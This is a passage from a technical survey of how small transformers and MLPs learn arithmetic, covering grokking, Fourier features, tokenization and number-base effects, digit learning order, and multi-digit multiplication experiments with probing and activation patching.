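To test how much the vote depends on having diverse frequencies and phases, He and colleagues built networks modulo 23 with 128 neurons and a fixed total strength. The average loss was 1.64 with one frequency, 0.60 with two, 0.029 with four and $7.4\times10^{-15}$ with all 11. When they used every frequency but restricted the phases to a fifth of the circle, the loss was 4.82, which is worse than uniform guessing. Using all frequencies is the most efficient choice for this type of network, so transformers' use of only a handful needs a separate explanation.

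They also replaced the ReLU in a trained network with other functions, without retraining it. Accuracy stayed at 100 per cent with the absolute value, the square and the fourth power, but fell to chance with $x$ and $x^3$. The finished network therefore relies on the part of ReLU that treats positive and negative inputs alike, a property a squaring neuron shares. This supports using the squaring neuron, which is simpler, to explain how a trained network adds, but it is less relevant to how training proceeds.

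### Three stages of grokking

The proofs of He and colleagues assume training on the complete table, which leaves no unseen sums, so grokking cannot occur. They base their account of grokking on an experiment with a ReLU network trained on 75 per cent of the table modulo 23, with a weight decay of 2.

In the first stage, the network memorises the training pairs. It first learns those that appear in both orders, such as 3 + 5 and 5 + 3, while its accuracy on pairs that appear in only one order falls to zero. It learns those pairs afterwards. By the end of this stage, it also answers about 70 per cent of the test questions correctly, but only because it treats both orders alike and has seen these sums in reverse during training. It fails on all other test questions. One frequency already stands out in each neuron, with many others mixed in.

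In the second stage, the loss still drives the weights up while weight decay removes the weaker frequencies, and the test loss drops sharply. The third stage begins around step 10,000. The training loss is now almost zero, so weight decay dominates, the weights shrink and test accuracy slowly approaches 100 per cent. These stages do not match the three phases that Nanda and colleagues describe, in which the total weight was already falling before the test loss dropped.

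In *Two Speeds of Learning*, Chou, Uzdelewicz and colleagues (2026) tracked the final matrix separately from the rest of the network, in both MLPs and transformers, on tasks that included addition modulo 113. The internal representation improved gradually from early in training, while the final matrix adapted faster to the training examples. They dispute the account in which a network first fits the data with nearly fixed internal features, then suddenly learns new ones. Gradual improvement fits the competition between frequencies better than a sudden switch does, since the frequencies that eventually dominate grow from the first steps.

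### Deriving the waves from the data

The analysis by He and colleagues describes the weights in terms of waves from the start. Wang, Yao and colleagues (2026) object in *Probability-Signature Dynamics* that this assumes the right basis, and they instead derive the basis from the training data.

Their method starts from simple statistics of the table. The first number alone reveals nothing about the answer, because every answer occurs equally often with it. The useful information is how the second number and the answer pair up for each first number. If the first number is 3, the answer is always the second number shifted by 3. Written as a matrix, this pairing is a cyclic shift, with a different shift for each first number. Shifting a wave changes its phase but not its frequency, so none of the shifts mixes one frequency with another. Wang and colleagues show that for small weights these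 shifts determine the main part of the gradient. The training equations therefore separate into one set for each frequency, without anyone choosing the waves in advance.

The same reasoning applies to modular multiplication, where the shifts act on the logarithms. Wang and colleagues themselves applied their method to XOR, which adds binary digits without carrying, and report that trained networks showed the predicted frequencies.

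In their analysis, a neuron survives weight decay only if one of its frequencies starts growing rapidly before the decay shrinks the neuron to almost nothing. They tested this on networks trained on 80 per cent of the table, with a tenth of the training answers replaced by random ones. Most neurons shrank towards zero, and the few that grew were concentrated on one frequency. The results depended strongly on the strength of weight decay, $\lambda$.

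| Weight decay $\lambda$ | Result |
|---|---|
| 0 | Fits all training answers, including the random ones, but fails on the test set |
| 0.0001 | Fits all training answers and generalises |
| 0.0005 | Generalises and ignores the random answers |
| 0.001 | Does not converge |

The first row differs from Gromov's result without weight decay, but Gromov used a different loss function and had no random answers in the data, so the experiments do not show what caused the difference.

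### How far the theory reaches

The theorems cover only part of what researchers have observed. Nearly all of them concern networks with one hidden layer. Morwani and colleagues assume squaring neurons and a special norm, while He and colleagues assume squaring neurons and small initial weights for their main results. Wang and colleagues allow other smooth activations, which excludes ReLU because it has a corner at zero. Varma and colleagues studied transformers, but their evidence there is experimental. No result derives the algorithm of Nanda and colleagues' mainline model, which has attention, a learned embedding table and five frequencies. Work on the simpler networks is also unfinished. *Gradient Flow Through Diagram Expansions* (2026), for example, is an attempt to find explicit formulas for how their loss falls over time.

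None of these theories covers carries, and a comparable theory for them may not exist yet. A single digit sum is addition modulo 10, so Gromov's formula applies to it, but a carry lacks the symmetry that the other results depend on. In modular addition, adding 1 to the first number always moves the answer one step around the circle, whereas a carry changes only when the column's sum crosses a threshold.

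The efficiency argument would also have to change for networks that see fresh sums at every step. The main alternative to the exact algorithm is then a rule that fails only on long chains of carries, which may need less weight than computing the full carry. This rule would have a poor margin, because the margin depends on the sum the network handles worst, but gradient descent reduces the average loss.

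## Training experiments on addition: tokens, number base, data and pretraining

The theory of Fourier solutions starts from addition modulo 113, where sums wrap around as if on a circle. Ordinary addition does not wrap around (412 + 268 is 680), but a network may still have to compute remainders, depending on how its vocabulary splits numbers into tokens. Several groups have changed the tokens, the number base, the training data or the starting weights, and compared what the networks learned.

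### One token or several

In *Convergent Evolution*, Fu, Zhou and colleagues (2026) trained 12-layer transformers with about 300 million weights to add, starting from random weights. The networks used Llama 3's vocabulary, in which every whole number from 0 to 999 is one token and longer numbers are split into groups of three digits. In one task the numbers had up to nine digits, so most took two or three tokens. In the other, both numbers and their sum stayed below 1,000 and took one token each. There are about 500,000 such pairs of numbers, and the networks saw each pair roughly 1,000 times. Fu and colleagues ran both tasks with two random seeds and two optimisers (the rules that turn errors into weight changes): AdamW, a standard choice, and Muon, a newer one.

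They then applied a Fourier transform to the 1,000 number vectors in the embedding table and fitted a linear probe to them. The probe is a simple classifier that tests whether numbers with the same remainder after division by $T$ can be told apart from the rest. Its score is

$$\kappa = \frac{\text{accuracy}-1/T}{1-1/T},$$

which is 0 for guessing and 100 per cent for a perfect classifier.

With nine-digit numbers, the AdamW and Muon optimisers both produced sharp waves at the same periods and near-perfect probe scores for remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10. Accuracy rose smoothly, without grokking. With single-token numbers, one AdamW run grokked after 1.5 to 2 billion training tokens, while the other never fully fitted its training sums and did no better than chance on unseen ones. Muon also produced waves, but at frequencies that match none of these remainders, and its probe scores stayed near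 chance.

The reason lies in the carries between tokens. To work out 412,735 + 268,590, a network has to add 735 and 590, write 325 and carry 1 to the next group, where 412 + 268 + 1 gives 681. If $a_i$ and $b_i$ are the tokens in group $i$ and $\gamma_i$ is the incoming carry, each token of the answer is

$$c_i = (a_i+b_i+\gamma_i) \bmod 1000.$$

Long addition in three-digit tokens is therefore a series of modular additions. When each number is a single token, the sums don't wrap around. As Fu and colleagues point out, the training sums would look the same modulo 1000 or modulo 1111. The networks also use the same embedding table to read numbers and to score answers, so any requirement on the answers directly affects the number vectors.

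This explains why a circle helps, but not why the periods are 2, 5 and 10. Fu and colleagues argue that the task favours power at frequencies whose waves repeat every 1,000 numbers, and that the same argument applies to every divisor of 1000. But in a table of 1,000 numbers, those are all the frequencies except the constant, so high power there shows only that the vectors differ from one another. A better explanation may be the preference for exact cosets that McCracken and colleagues found with a composite modulus. A wave of period 10 produces such cosets for modulus 1000 because it determines the last digit of the answer but not the other two.

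The two tasks also differ in the size of the numbers and in how often each sum recurs, so Fu and colleagues repeated the comparison on six-digit addition and changed only the tokens. With three-digit tokens, the network learned the waves and the probes succeeded. With six-digit tokens, so that most of the numbers were a single token, it did not learn the waves and the probes failed. But a vocabulary of six-digit tokens also needs up to a million number vectors instead of a thousand, so each one receives far less training.

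Kruthoff's two-layer networks computed sums below 1,000 perfectly with one token per digit, so the sums are not the obstacle. Those networks were much smaller, and their weight decay may also have differed. Fu and colleagues' single-token runs do not show what stronger weight decay would produce, because the paper lists a weight decay of only 0.01, a hundredth of that in Nanda and colleagues' mainline model.

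Splitting a number into several tokens helps only if the split is regular. In *Investigating the Limitations of Transformers with Simple Arithmetic Tasks*, Nogueira, Jiang and Lin (2021) fine-tuned T5, a pretrained language model, on 1,000 addition examples. T5's default vocabulary might split 132 into 1 and 32 but 232 into 23 and 2, and with it the model failed completely from five digits upwards. When they marked every digit with its place value, accuracy stayed close to 100 per cent up to 15 digits. With enough training data, every way of writing the numbers reached at least 97 per cent, so the notation mattered mainly when examples were scarce.

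### Changing the number base

If the tokens create the modular task, a different number base should change the periods. Fu and colleagues trained networks on six-digit addition in three bases. The probes perfectly recovered remainders modulo 2, 5 and 10 in base 10, and modulo 3, 5 and 15 in base 15. In base 16, the waves appeared at arbitrary frequencies and the probes stayed at chance. The familiar periods therefore come from decimal notation rather than the architecture.

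Fu and colleagues explain the base-16 result with the Chinese remainder theorem. Addition modulo 10 splits into independent additions modulo 2 and modulo 5, and addition modulo 15 splits into additions modulo 3 and modulo 5, but addition modulo 16 has no such split because 16 is a power of 2. This cannot be the whole explanation, because in any even base the parity of a sum depends only on the parity of the two numbers, so a network could still use remainders modulo 2 to narrow down the answer.

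The base-16 networks could still have an orderly method even though the probes perform at chance. A probe for odd and even numbers would also find little in a network that adds modulo 113 by rotation, although its algorithm is exact, and the frequencies of its waves look just as arbitrary. The single-token networks trained with Muon could also have an orderly method. Their sums never wrap, so a network could place the numbers on a circle of almost any size and still add by rotation. Removing the waves and measuring the damage would test whether the networks do this, but Fu and colleagues report spectra and probes, not ablations.

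The successful probes are similarly limited, because they show only that a number's last digit is easy to read from its vector. A network needs more than that to add modulo 1000, and the number vectors alone cannot show how it carries from one token to the next.

### Waves that a network cannot use

A Fourier spectrum can also have a peak at period $T$ when numbers are not cleanly separated by their remainder modulo $T$. Fu and colleagues prove that if $N$ numbers are grouped by this remainder, the variance between the group averages equals the power at period $T$ and its harmonics, divided by $N$. If that power is zero, the averages coincide and a linear probe cannot separate the groups. But the power does not measure the scatter within each group, and wide scatter can make the groups overlap even when their averages differ.

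They illustrate this with a code that gives each number $n$ a single value,

$$e(n) = A\,(n \bmod 10) + B\,\lfloor n/10 \rfloor,$$

where the last term counts the complete tens in $n$. With $A = 5$ and $B = 0.03$, the numbers from 0 to 999 form ten separate clusters, one for each last digit. With $B = 31$, the power at period 10 is exactly the same, but numbers with different last digits alternate along the line, and the best linear classifier barely beats guessing.

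The gap also appears in trained models. Fu and colleagues trained several architectures on 10 billion tokens of educational web text and again examined the number vectors. The vectors from every model had peaks at periods 2, 5 and 10, as did a plain count of how often each number occurs in the text. For remainders modulo 10, the transformer trained with the Muon optimizer scored 85.4 per cent. An LSTM, an older kind of recurrent network, had more power at period 10 than the transformer but scored at chance. With residual connections, which add each layer's input to its output as in a transformer, it scored 39 per cent.

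To find out where the usable code comes from, they kept the transformer fixed and corrupted the text in different ways. The peaks remained after every change, but at least some changes lowered the probe scores.

| Training text | Score for remainders modulo 10 |
|---|---|
| Unaltered | 85.4% |
| At most eight numbers visible together | 77.2% |
| Context limited to 64 tokens | 72.0% |
| Only one number visible at a time | 45.0% |
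| Context limited to two tokens | 40.6% |
| Numbers replaced by sequences from other documents | 28.8% |
| Every number replaced by a random draw | chance |

The last row keeps only the frequency of each number, so frequency alone is enough to produce the peaks. A usable code also needs information about which words and numbers occur together, and no single source of that information accounts for the whole score. Both the peaks and the scores grew gradually during this training. Broad text can therefore lead to much the same number code as long addition, though the code develops differently and without grokking.

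Fu and colleagues also trained two of these models further on addition. The model trained on unaltered text learned six-digit and nine-digit sums much faster than the model trained on text with random numbers. Both models had the peaks, so the peaks cannot explain the difference. The usable code may explain it, but the random numbers also kept the second model from learning anything else about numbers from its text.

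They direct their warning about spectra at Nanda and colleagues, among others. It is a weak objection to the mainline model, because the network failed when Nanda and colleagues removed the key frequencies. It applies more to studies that examine only patterns in the weights and activations, such as Nguyen's analysis of multiplication.

### Starting from pretrained numbers

Zhou, Fu and colleagues (2024), in *Pre-trained Large Language Models Use Fourier Features to Compute Addition*, tested whether training from scratch on a narrow task is enough for a large model to find a clean solution for small sums. They trained GPT-2-XL, a language model with 48 layers and about 1.5 billion weights, on 27,400 questions in five phrasings, such as "Put together 15 and 93." They used numbers up to 260 so that every sum was a single token.

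The pretrained model reached 99.74 per cent accuracy after further training on these questions. The same architecture with random starting weights reached 94.44 per cent and showed no prominent waves in its number vectors or in its layers' contributions to the logits. All its predictions fell within 2 of the correct answer, and a single MLP, in layer 40, determined them. This network seems to estimate the size of the sum and sometimes miss by one or two. Estimating is a natural solution here because each number is a single token and the sums don't wrap around, so neighbouring numbers always have neighbouring sums.

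The smaller GPT-2, with 124 million weights, did worse when trained from scratch, with 53.95 per cent accuracy. When Zhou and colleagues gave it the pretrained model's number vectors, kept those fixed and trained everything else from random weights, accuracy rose to 100 per cent with all five seeds, and training was much faster.

Pretraining made the solution more exact here, the opposite of what one would expect from a simple contrast between narrow and broad training. The experiment does not show which property of the pretrained vectors helped, because they both contain waves and group numbers by size, and Zhou and colleagues did not test vectors with only one of these properties. Fu and colleagues cite later work in which building waves directly into the number vectors improved arithmetic learning, which makes the waves the more likely cause.

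The comparison of the two GPT-2-XL models is less controlled, because the one that started from random weights trained for ten times as many passes through the data, at ten times the learning rate. It also had far more weights than the modular adders, and its task, unlike theirs, has no circular structure. Its failure to learn a Fourier solution therefore shows that training from scratch is not sufficient to produce one, but doesn't show which of these differences was responsible.

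### The order in which digits are learned

With one token per digit, researchers can follow each digit separately during training. Zhao, Uppaal and colleagues (2026), in *Shattered Compositionality*, trained transformers with about 10 million weights to add four numbers below 1,000. The networks learned the thousands digit of the answer first, then the hundreds, the tens and the units, which is the reverse of how pupils work. Writing the answer backwards, with the units first, did not change the order of learning.

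Zhao and colleagues explain this by the signals in the data, which they measure as mutual information, or how much knowing one quantity reduces the uncertainty about another. The hundreds digit of one of the four numbers gives some information about the thousands digit of the sum. But the units digit of one number alone gives no information about the units digit of the sum, because the other three numbers make every result equally likely. It does give information once the carry is known. For example, if the units column carries 3, its four digits sum to between 30 and 36, so if one of them is 3, the others must all be 9 and the answer digit must be 0. A network that has learned something about the carries from the higher digits therefore gains a signal for the lower ones.

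To test this, Zhao and colleagues replaced the thousands digit of every training answer with a random digit from 0 to 3. The lower digits then stayed mostly near chance, even after hundreds of thousands of steps. Because random targets could do harm by adding noise, they also ran a version that kept the correct answers but ignored errors in the thousands digit during training. The error rate on the three lower digits again stayed near 90 per cent, which is chance. This included the units digit, even though it needs no carry. It is the sum of four digits modulo 10, so the network could in principle have learned it without the others.

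The order was the same in networks with 20 million and 100 million weights, and in Pythia-1B, a pretrained language model that Zhao and colleagues trained further on the same task. The order may depend on the number of addends. In the adder of Quirke and Barez, which adds two numbers, the units digit settled quickly. Zhao and colleagues measured only the networks' outputs, so the order of learning does not reveal the finished procedure. The accurate adders of Quirke and colleagues resolve carries exactly, and a network that learns the leading digits first could still end up doing the same.

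Narrow training can also leave a network with competing partial rules. Zhao and colleagues trained a network to sort four numbers of three or four digits, and it ended with an error rate of 1.7 per cent. Some of its errors joined the first digits of one input to the last digits of another, producing a number that was not in the question, which an exact sorting procedure would never do. This fault appeared in 6.6 per cent of answers to test questions in which two comparisons between digits pointed in opposite directions, against 3.6 per cent when the comparisons agreed.

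The effect of writing answers backwards is less settled. *Teaching Arithmetic to Small Transformers* (Lee, Lee and colleagues, 2023) trained the same architecture to add two numbers of up to three digits. With answers in the usual order, accuracy levelled off slightly above 85 per cent, even with 10,000 examples. With reversed answers, accuracy jumped sharply at around 2,500 examples, and the network learned to add perfectly. Zhao and colleagues found instead that networks learned faster overall with the usual order. They used four addends and a million examples, and either could explain the difference.

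Besides changing the order, Lee and colleagues put a marker at each end of the reversed examples but not the normal ones, although they report that padding or markers helped both formats. Models that write the answer in the usual order, from the left, can exceed 85 per cent accuracy. Quirke and colleagues trained accurate adders this way, using much more data and extra examples of cascading carries.

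Although the network reached perfect accuracy with reversed answers, it seems to have learned partly separate tables for each column rather than one rule for all of them. When Lee and colleagues removed every number with a 5 in the units place from the training data, the network correctly answered only 66 per cent of questions with a 5 there, even though it had seen 5 in the other places.

### Adding numbers that must first be looked up

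Large language models rarely train on a single operation, so it matters whether a network still learns a clean addition algorithm when it also has to do something else. *Assign and Add* tests this on a small scale. A two-layer network is given assignments such as b = 17 and then a sum modulo 59, in which either term can be a number or one of 12 variables.

The network first learned to add plain numbers, within about 5,000 steps. Its accuracy on sums with variables then jumped within 100 steps, as its attention began to find the assigned values. Between steps 14,500 and 16,000 it also corrected a remaining weakness with the variable b in a position where b had never appeared in training. The network answered 99.4 per cent of questions correctly when the pair of numbers had not appeared in training in any form, including as values of variables.

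The network uses one adder for all these questions. The input to its MLP is nearly the same for 3 + 4 as for b + b′ when the two variables stand for 3 and 4. In both cases, the input closely matches the sum of the two numbers' vectors after the second attention layer has transformed them. The Pizza algorithm also starts from such a sum. When the researchers fed these sums directly to the MLP, it added 99.94 per cent of all pairs correctly. The neuron they display combines two waves of the same frequency, one for each number, as in the earlier modular adders.

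The network therefore still learned the Fourier adder when given the extra task, but it had few alternatives, because the researchers had removed the first layer's MLP and left only one place to combine the two numbers. A larger network could build separate adders for numbers and variables. The detailed analysis covers only one run, although a second run showed the same jumps in accuracy. The network handled sums of two variables only if training included at least about one such sum for every five sums of plain numbers.

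### Which conditions have been isolated

Few of these experiments change exactly one thing. The table lists the main comparisons with whatever else differed between the networks.

| Condition | Effect | What else changed |
|---|---|---|
| Three-digit or six-digit tokens | Waves and usable remainders only with three-digit tokens | Number of vectors and the training each receives |
| Base 10, 15 or 16 | Periods follow the base | Range of the numbers |
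| Residual connections in an LSTM | Usable remainders appear | Nothing apparent |
| Which words and numbers occur together in the text | Usable remainders weaken, peaks remain | Other knowledge about numbers |
| Pretrained number vectors in GPT-2 | From 54 to 100 per cent accuracy | Vectors stay fixed during training |
| Training signal for the highest digit | Lower digits are not learned without it | Nothing apparent |
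| Reversed answers | From about 85 to 100 per cent accuracy | Markers around each example |
| Pretraining of all of GPT-2-XL | From 94 to nearly 100 per cent accuracy | Learning rate and length of training |

The evidence is strongest for the tokens, because the results for different tasks, vocabularies and bases all fit the same explanation. But most rows concern accuracy or the number vectors, while Zhou and colleagues and *Assign and Add* follow the computation from layer to layer. No experiment has tested the breadth of training in a comparable way. Lee and colleagues came closest when they mixed arithmetic with Shakespeare's plays in varying proportions, but they measured how well the networks performed, not how they added.

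## Training experiments on multi-digit multiplication

Multi-digit multiplication tests whether small size and narrow training are enough to produce a clean algorithm. The task is as narrow as addition, and pupils solve it with single-digit products and sums. Yet small transformers trained in the ordinary way, on questions and answers alone, mostly fail to learn it. The networks that succeeded needed some change to the data, the notation or the training signal. (Multiplication modulo a prime is easier, because it is addition with the numbers renamed.)

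### Why the middle digits are hard

Let $a_i$ and $b_j$ be the digits of the two numbers, counted from 0 at the units. Column $k$ of the answer collects every single-digit product whose positions add up to $k$, plus the carry from the column to its right:

$$s_k=\sum_{i+j=k}a_ib_j,\qquad \hat c_k=s_k+r_{k-1},\qquad c_k=\hat c_k \bmod 10,\qquad r_k=\lfloor \hat c_k/10\rfloor.$$

The last digit of the column total $\hat c_k$ is the answer digit $c_k$, and the digits before it form the carry $r_k$. For 5176 × 9739 = 50,409,064, the columns are as follows.

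| Column | Single-digit products | Their sum | Carry in | Total | Digit |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 6×9 | 54 | 0 | 54 | 4 |
| 1 | 7×9, 6×3 | 81 | 5 | 86 | 6 |
| 2 | 1×9, 7×3, 6×7 | 72 | 8 | 80 | 0 |
| 3 | 5×9, 1×3, 7×7, 6×9 | 151 | 8 | 159 | 9 |
| 4 | 5×3, 1×7, 7×9 | 85 | 15 | 100 | 0 |
| 5 | 5×7, 1×9 | 44 | 10 | 54 | 4 |
| 6 | 5×9 | 45 | 5 | 50 | 0 |
| 7 | none | 0 | 5 | 5 | 5 |

When two numbers are added, the carry is only ever 0 or 1, but when two four-digit numbers are multiplied, it can be as large as 35. A rule that ignores carries gets about half of the digits in a sum right, but does about as well as guessing on the middle digits of a product.

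### Depth and easier questions

Multiplying by a single digit is close to addition. Qiu, Li and colleagues (2024), in *Dissecting Multiplication in Transformers*, trained one-layer transformers to multiply five-digit numbers by one digit. With three attention heads, accuracy was 89.8 per cent when the network wrote the answer from left to right and 99.3 per cent when it wrote the units first. The left-to-right network's heads cover only three neighbouring digits at a time, which is too few for long chains of carries. In the units-first network, one head mainly reads answer digits already written.

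In their 2026 paper, Qiu and colleagues ablated the heads of a units-first network and concluded that each has its own well-defined role. Removing the head they link to carries raised the loss on carry questions from 0.001 to 7.8. Removing either of the other two raised it to about 1. They call this a minor impact, but guessing at random among ten digits would give a loss of only 2.3. The heads' roles therefore seem to overlap more than Qiu and colleagues concluded.

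The one-layer networks got every answer wrong when multiplying two five-digit numbers. Accuracy fell sharply when the second number had more than one non-zero digit. The left-to-right network scored 85.3 per cent with one non-zero digit, 5.2 per cent with two neighbouring ones and 0.2 per cent with three. Accuracy stayed fairly high for the digits at the ends of the answer but fell to chance for those in the middle, where most products overlap.

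Qiu and colleagues then tried adding layers, reversing the digits of the answers, and adding easy questions in which the second number has only one non-zero digit.

| Changes | Accuracy on five-digit by five-digit products |
|---|---|
| None | 0.0% |
| More layers | 1.6% |
| More layers and reversed answers | 8.7% |
| More layers and easy questions | 64.9% |
| All three | 99.9% |

Easy questions did not help a one-layer network, and too many of them harmed deeper ones. The 2026 paper gives much higher figures for the first two combinations, 79.1 per cent for more layers alone and 99.9 per cent when the answers are also reversed. These figures match the 2024 results for 12-layer networks in a comparison that seems to include the easy questions, so the lower figures probably better reflect the effects of depth and reversal without those questions. The 2024 paper lists only 2,000 training steps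 of 64 questions each, and longer training might have eliminated some of the failures.

### Learning from written steps that disappear

In *Why Can't Transformers Learn Multiplication?*, Bai, Pres and colleagues (2025) trained a two-layer transformer with four heads per layer, from random weights, on 80,800 products of four-digit numbers. Both questions and answers were written with the units digit first. The network got about 81 per cent of individual digits right, but fewer than 1 per cent of its answers were entirely correct. It learned the two lowest digits and the highest one first, then the third-lowest, but never the four in between. Extending training to 60 passes through the data did not improve accuracy, and neither did using 12 layers of eight heads.

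A second network of the same size trained on the same products, but at first its examples included written working. For 12 × 34, the working lists 48 and 360, followed by the running sum, 408. After each pass through the training data, Bai and colleagues removed eight more tokens from the start of the working, until only the question and answer were left. This method is called implicit chain-of-thought. After 13 passes, the network answered all 1,000 test questions correctly without writing any steps.

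The failing network was therefore large enough to do the task, but ordinary training did not find weights that work. This is the clearest evidence that training a small network on a narrow task does not guarantee that it will learn an accurate procedure, let alone a clean one.

In the successful network, heads in the first layer attend to pairs of digits, one from each number, and store information about them at the current position. When the network produces an answer digit, heads in the second layer attend to the positions that hold the pairs for that digit. For example, $c_2$ depends on the products $a_2b_0$, $a_1b_1$ and $a_0b_2$. The network stores the first pair at the position of $b_0$ and the other two at the position of $b_2$. The carry depends on pairs for the column to the right, which the network retrieves from the position of $c_0$.

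Bai and colleagues say that the network stores partial products, but their own formula describes a sum. If a head gives weight $\alpha$ to $a_i$ and the rest to $b_j$, and $A_i$ and $B_j$ are the vectors it copies from them, its output is approximately

$$\alpha A_i+(1-\alpha)B_j.$$

With a fixed $\alpha$, this records which two digits to multiply but does not multiply them. A nonlinear step, probably in an MLP, has to compute the product, and the paper does not isolate that step.

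The digits form a pentagonal prism in the network's last layer. One direction separates even from odd digits, and the five digits in each group form a pentagon. These two patterns correspond to waves of periods 2 and 5, which also appear in the addition networks of Fu and colleagues. Six Fourier terms explain 99 per cent of the variance in the last layer and 84 per cent in the embeddings. The 84 per cent is weaker evidence than it looks, because six such terms would on average explain more than half of the variance in ten random numbers.

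A linear probe recovers the column total $\hat c_k$ much more accurately from the successful network than from the failing one. Changing one digit of the question also affects the middle digits of the successful network's answer as it should, but some of these effects are missing in the failing network. Bai and colleagues did not ablate or patch the stored pairs, so their account of storage and retrieval is based mainly on attention patterns.

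They tested their explanation of the failure by repairing ordinary training. They attached a simple linear readout to two heads in the second layer and added a penalty to the loss whenever a readout missed the correct column total:

$$\mathcal L=\mathcal L_{\text{answer}}+\lambda\,\frac12\sum_{h=1}^{2}\frac18\sum_{k=0}^{7}\big(z_k^h-\hat c_k\big)^2,$$

where $z_k^h$ is the readout from head $h$ when the network writes digit $k$. The two-layer network then reached 99 per cent accuracy without ever seeing written working. Its attention patterns resembled those of the first successful network, but one head also attended to all the digits it needed at once. The repair works only because someone already knows the right intermediate quantity.

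### Distance or the number of terms

Bai and colleagues attribute the failure to long-range dependencies, because a middle digit of the product depends on many tokens far apart in the question. Distance alone cannot be the obstacle, since models that add accurately pass carries across ten or more columns. The number of quantities the network has to combine seems at least as important.

Errors in written working support this. *Algorithmic Scratchpads and Curriculum Staging for Arithmetic Reasoning in Tiny Transformers* (2026) describes a six-layer network with about 10.6 million weights that wrote out single-digit products correctly, with the right number of zeros. It then had to sum as many as nine terms in one step, and it scored 0.0 per cent on multi-digit multiplication. For 983 × 43 it answered 43,992 instead of 42,269. The working that Bai and colleagues used avoids this one-step addition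 by giving a running sum.

Wei (2026), in *On the Mirage of Long-Range Dependency, with an Application to Integer Multiplication*, argues that the difficulty comes from writing the numbers in a line. Wei placed the products of all pairs of binary digits on a grid, where every step of long multiplication involves only neighbouring cells. A network with 321 weights learned the rule for one step from numbers of up to six binary digits. When Wei applied the network repeatedly, it made no errors in tests with up to 4,096 digits. A transformer also learned the single step perfectly but failed when repeating it on larger grids.

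Wei's result shows how simple the rule is when the layout suits it. But Wei supplied much of the procedure by hand, since the grid already contained the products and the training data gave the correct result of each step. Bai and colleagues asked the harder question of whether a network can find these steps from the answers alone.

### A space between the digits

A change in notation can also make the task learnable. In *Separators Make Carry Propagation Learnable*, Satariyan, Cousin and Biau trained six-layer transformers with 4.8 million weights on a million products of four-digit numbers. The networks wrote the answer from left to right, without intermediate steps. With spaces between the digits, three runs reached 89, 80 and 78 per cent accuracy. The only run without spaces reached 1 per cent, although its published training curve covers twice as many steps.

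A transformer predicts each token at the position before it, so when spaces separate the digits, it computes each answer digit at a position that has no digit of its own to represent. Satariyan and colleagues suggest that this is why spaces help, but spaces also nearly double the positions available for computation, and no experiment separates these effects. In the spaced format, the networks learned the outermost digits first and the two middle digits last. Zhao and colleagues saw a similar order in networks that multiplied 40-digit or 50-digit numbers by one digit, which learned from both ends at once.

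The training data may also have helped. Satariyan and colleagues included many questions with each number of carries from zero to seven, saying that questions with many carries are rare under uniform sampling. For random four-digit numbers, however, questions with few carries are the rare ones, since about six of the seven possible columns receive a carry on average. Balancing the data must therefore have added mostly easy questions, much as Qiu and colleagues did on purpose. The failure without spaces suggests that this was not enough by itself. If the 2,000 test questions were balanced in the same way, accuracy on random products could be lower than 89 per cent.

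### A carry on a ring

In the best network, the internal state at the space before a digit encodes the carry into that digit's column. The network has six layers, or blocks, numbered 0 to 5. After block 3, the states for column 3 form a ring, and the carry determines the angle. Questions with many carries fill more of the ring because they involve more different values. After block 5, the states group by answer digit instead.

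Satariyan and colleagues used activation patching to test whether the network uses this code. For each question, they looked for another with a different carry but the same sum of products in the column, and found an exact match at least 90 per cent of the time. Suppose that sum is 151 in both questions, and the carry is 10 in the first and 5 in the second. The totals are then 161 and 156, so the digits are 1 and 6. If the network uses this code, copying its state from the second question into the first should change the digit from 1 to 6.

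For column 3, this worked in 46 per cent of cases after block 2, 67 per cent after block 3 and 84 per cent after block 4. Patching any other position after the same blocks had almost no effect. The questions had to be matched for patching to work reliably. In a similar test on column 4, patching with an average over unmatched questions produced the expected digit only about 10 per cent of the time, compared with 85 to 95 per cent for matched questions.

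The carry into column 4 takes a different route. Patching the space before column 4's digit had no effect up to block 3. At blocks 2 and 3, patching the space before column 5's digit instead changed column 4's digit as predicted in 36 to 39 per cent of cases. The network writes column 5 first, and that digit depends on the carry into column 4 because this carry affects the carry into column 5. The carry into column 4 then begins to reach the space before its own digit, where patching after block 4 worked in 15 per cent of cases. The carry into column 5 also appears first at the neighbouring space. Satariyan and colleagues did not identify the heads that move it.

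The patching cannot show whether the copied state holds the carry or the column total. In the example above, the digit would be 6 whether the state held the carry of 5 or the total of 156. Copying the state from a question with a product sum of 143 and a carry of 5 would distinguish the two. The total there is 148, so the digit should be 6 if the state holds the carry and 8 if it holds the total. Satariyan and colleagues mention this kind of test but did not run it.

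### Whether 89 per cent can be clean

The network gets 11 per cent of questions wrong, so it has not learned a clean, exact algorithm for multiplication. Its errors are concentrated in the two middle digits and are almost always off by one. It therefore seems to compute nearly the right quantity and sometimes miss it slightly, whereas the one-layer adder of Quirke and Barez failed on a definite class of questions.

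It could do this without working through the columns in turn. The carry into column 3 is also

$$r_2=\left\lfloor\frac{s_2}{10}+\frac{s_1}{100}+\frac{s_0}{1000}\right\rfloor.$$

For 5176 × 9739 this gives 7.2 + 0.81 + 0.054 = 8.064, so the carry is 8. A network that estimated the sum as 7.99 would get a carry of 7, and its digit would be off by one. The same error could come from a little noise in a step-by-step procedure, or from a small error in the network's representation of the digits, which arranges them on a circle in order of value. The patching shows where the network holds the carry (or the total), but not how the network calculates it.

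The network that Bai and colleagues trained with disappearing steps is the more accurate of the two, but there is less causal evidence for how it works. A thousand correct answers cannot rule out a fault that affects one question in several hundred. Neither network passes all the tests that the best addition networks pass.

### Sums of many terms

Even addition is hard to learn with ordinary training when there are many terms and the network has to give the remainder of their sum. In *Making Hard Problems Easier with Custom Data Distributions and Loss Regularization*, Saxena, Alfarano and colleagues (2024) trained four-layer transformers to add 16 or more numbers modulo 257 and larger primes, a problem that matters for attacks on some encryption schemes. They gave the networks each number as a point on a circle, so the networks did not have to discover the representation that the Clock uses.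 With ordinary training on 16 random terms modulo 257, still only 1.3 per cent of answers were off by no more than 0.5 per cent of the modulus, about the rate expected from guessing.

Adding examples with many zero terms and slightly changing the loss raised this to 99.8 per cent, and to 96.1 per cent for 128 terms. Nearly all of the improvement came from the data, since the change to the loss made little difference in most of these sums. The networks learned sums with few non-zero terms before those with more.

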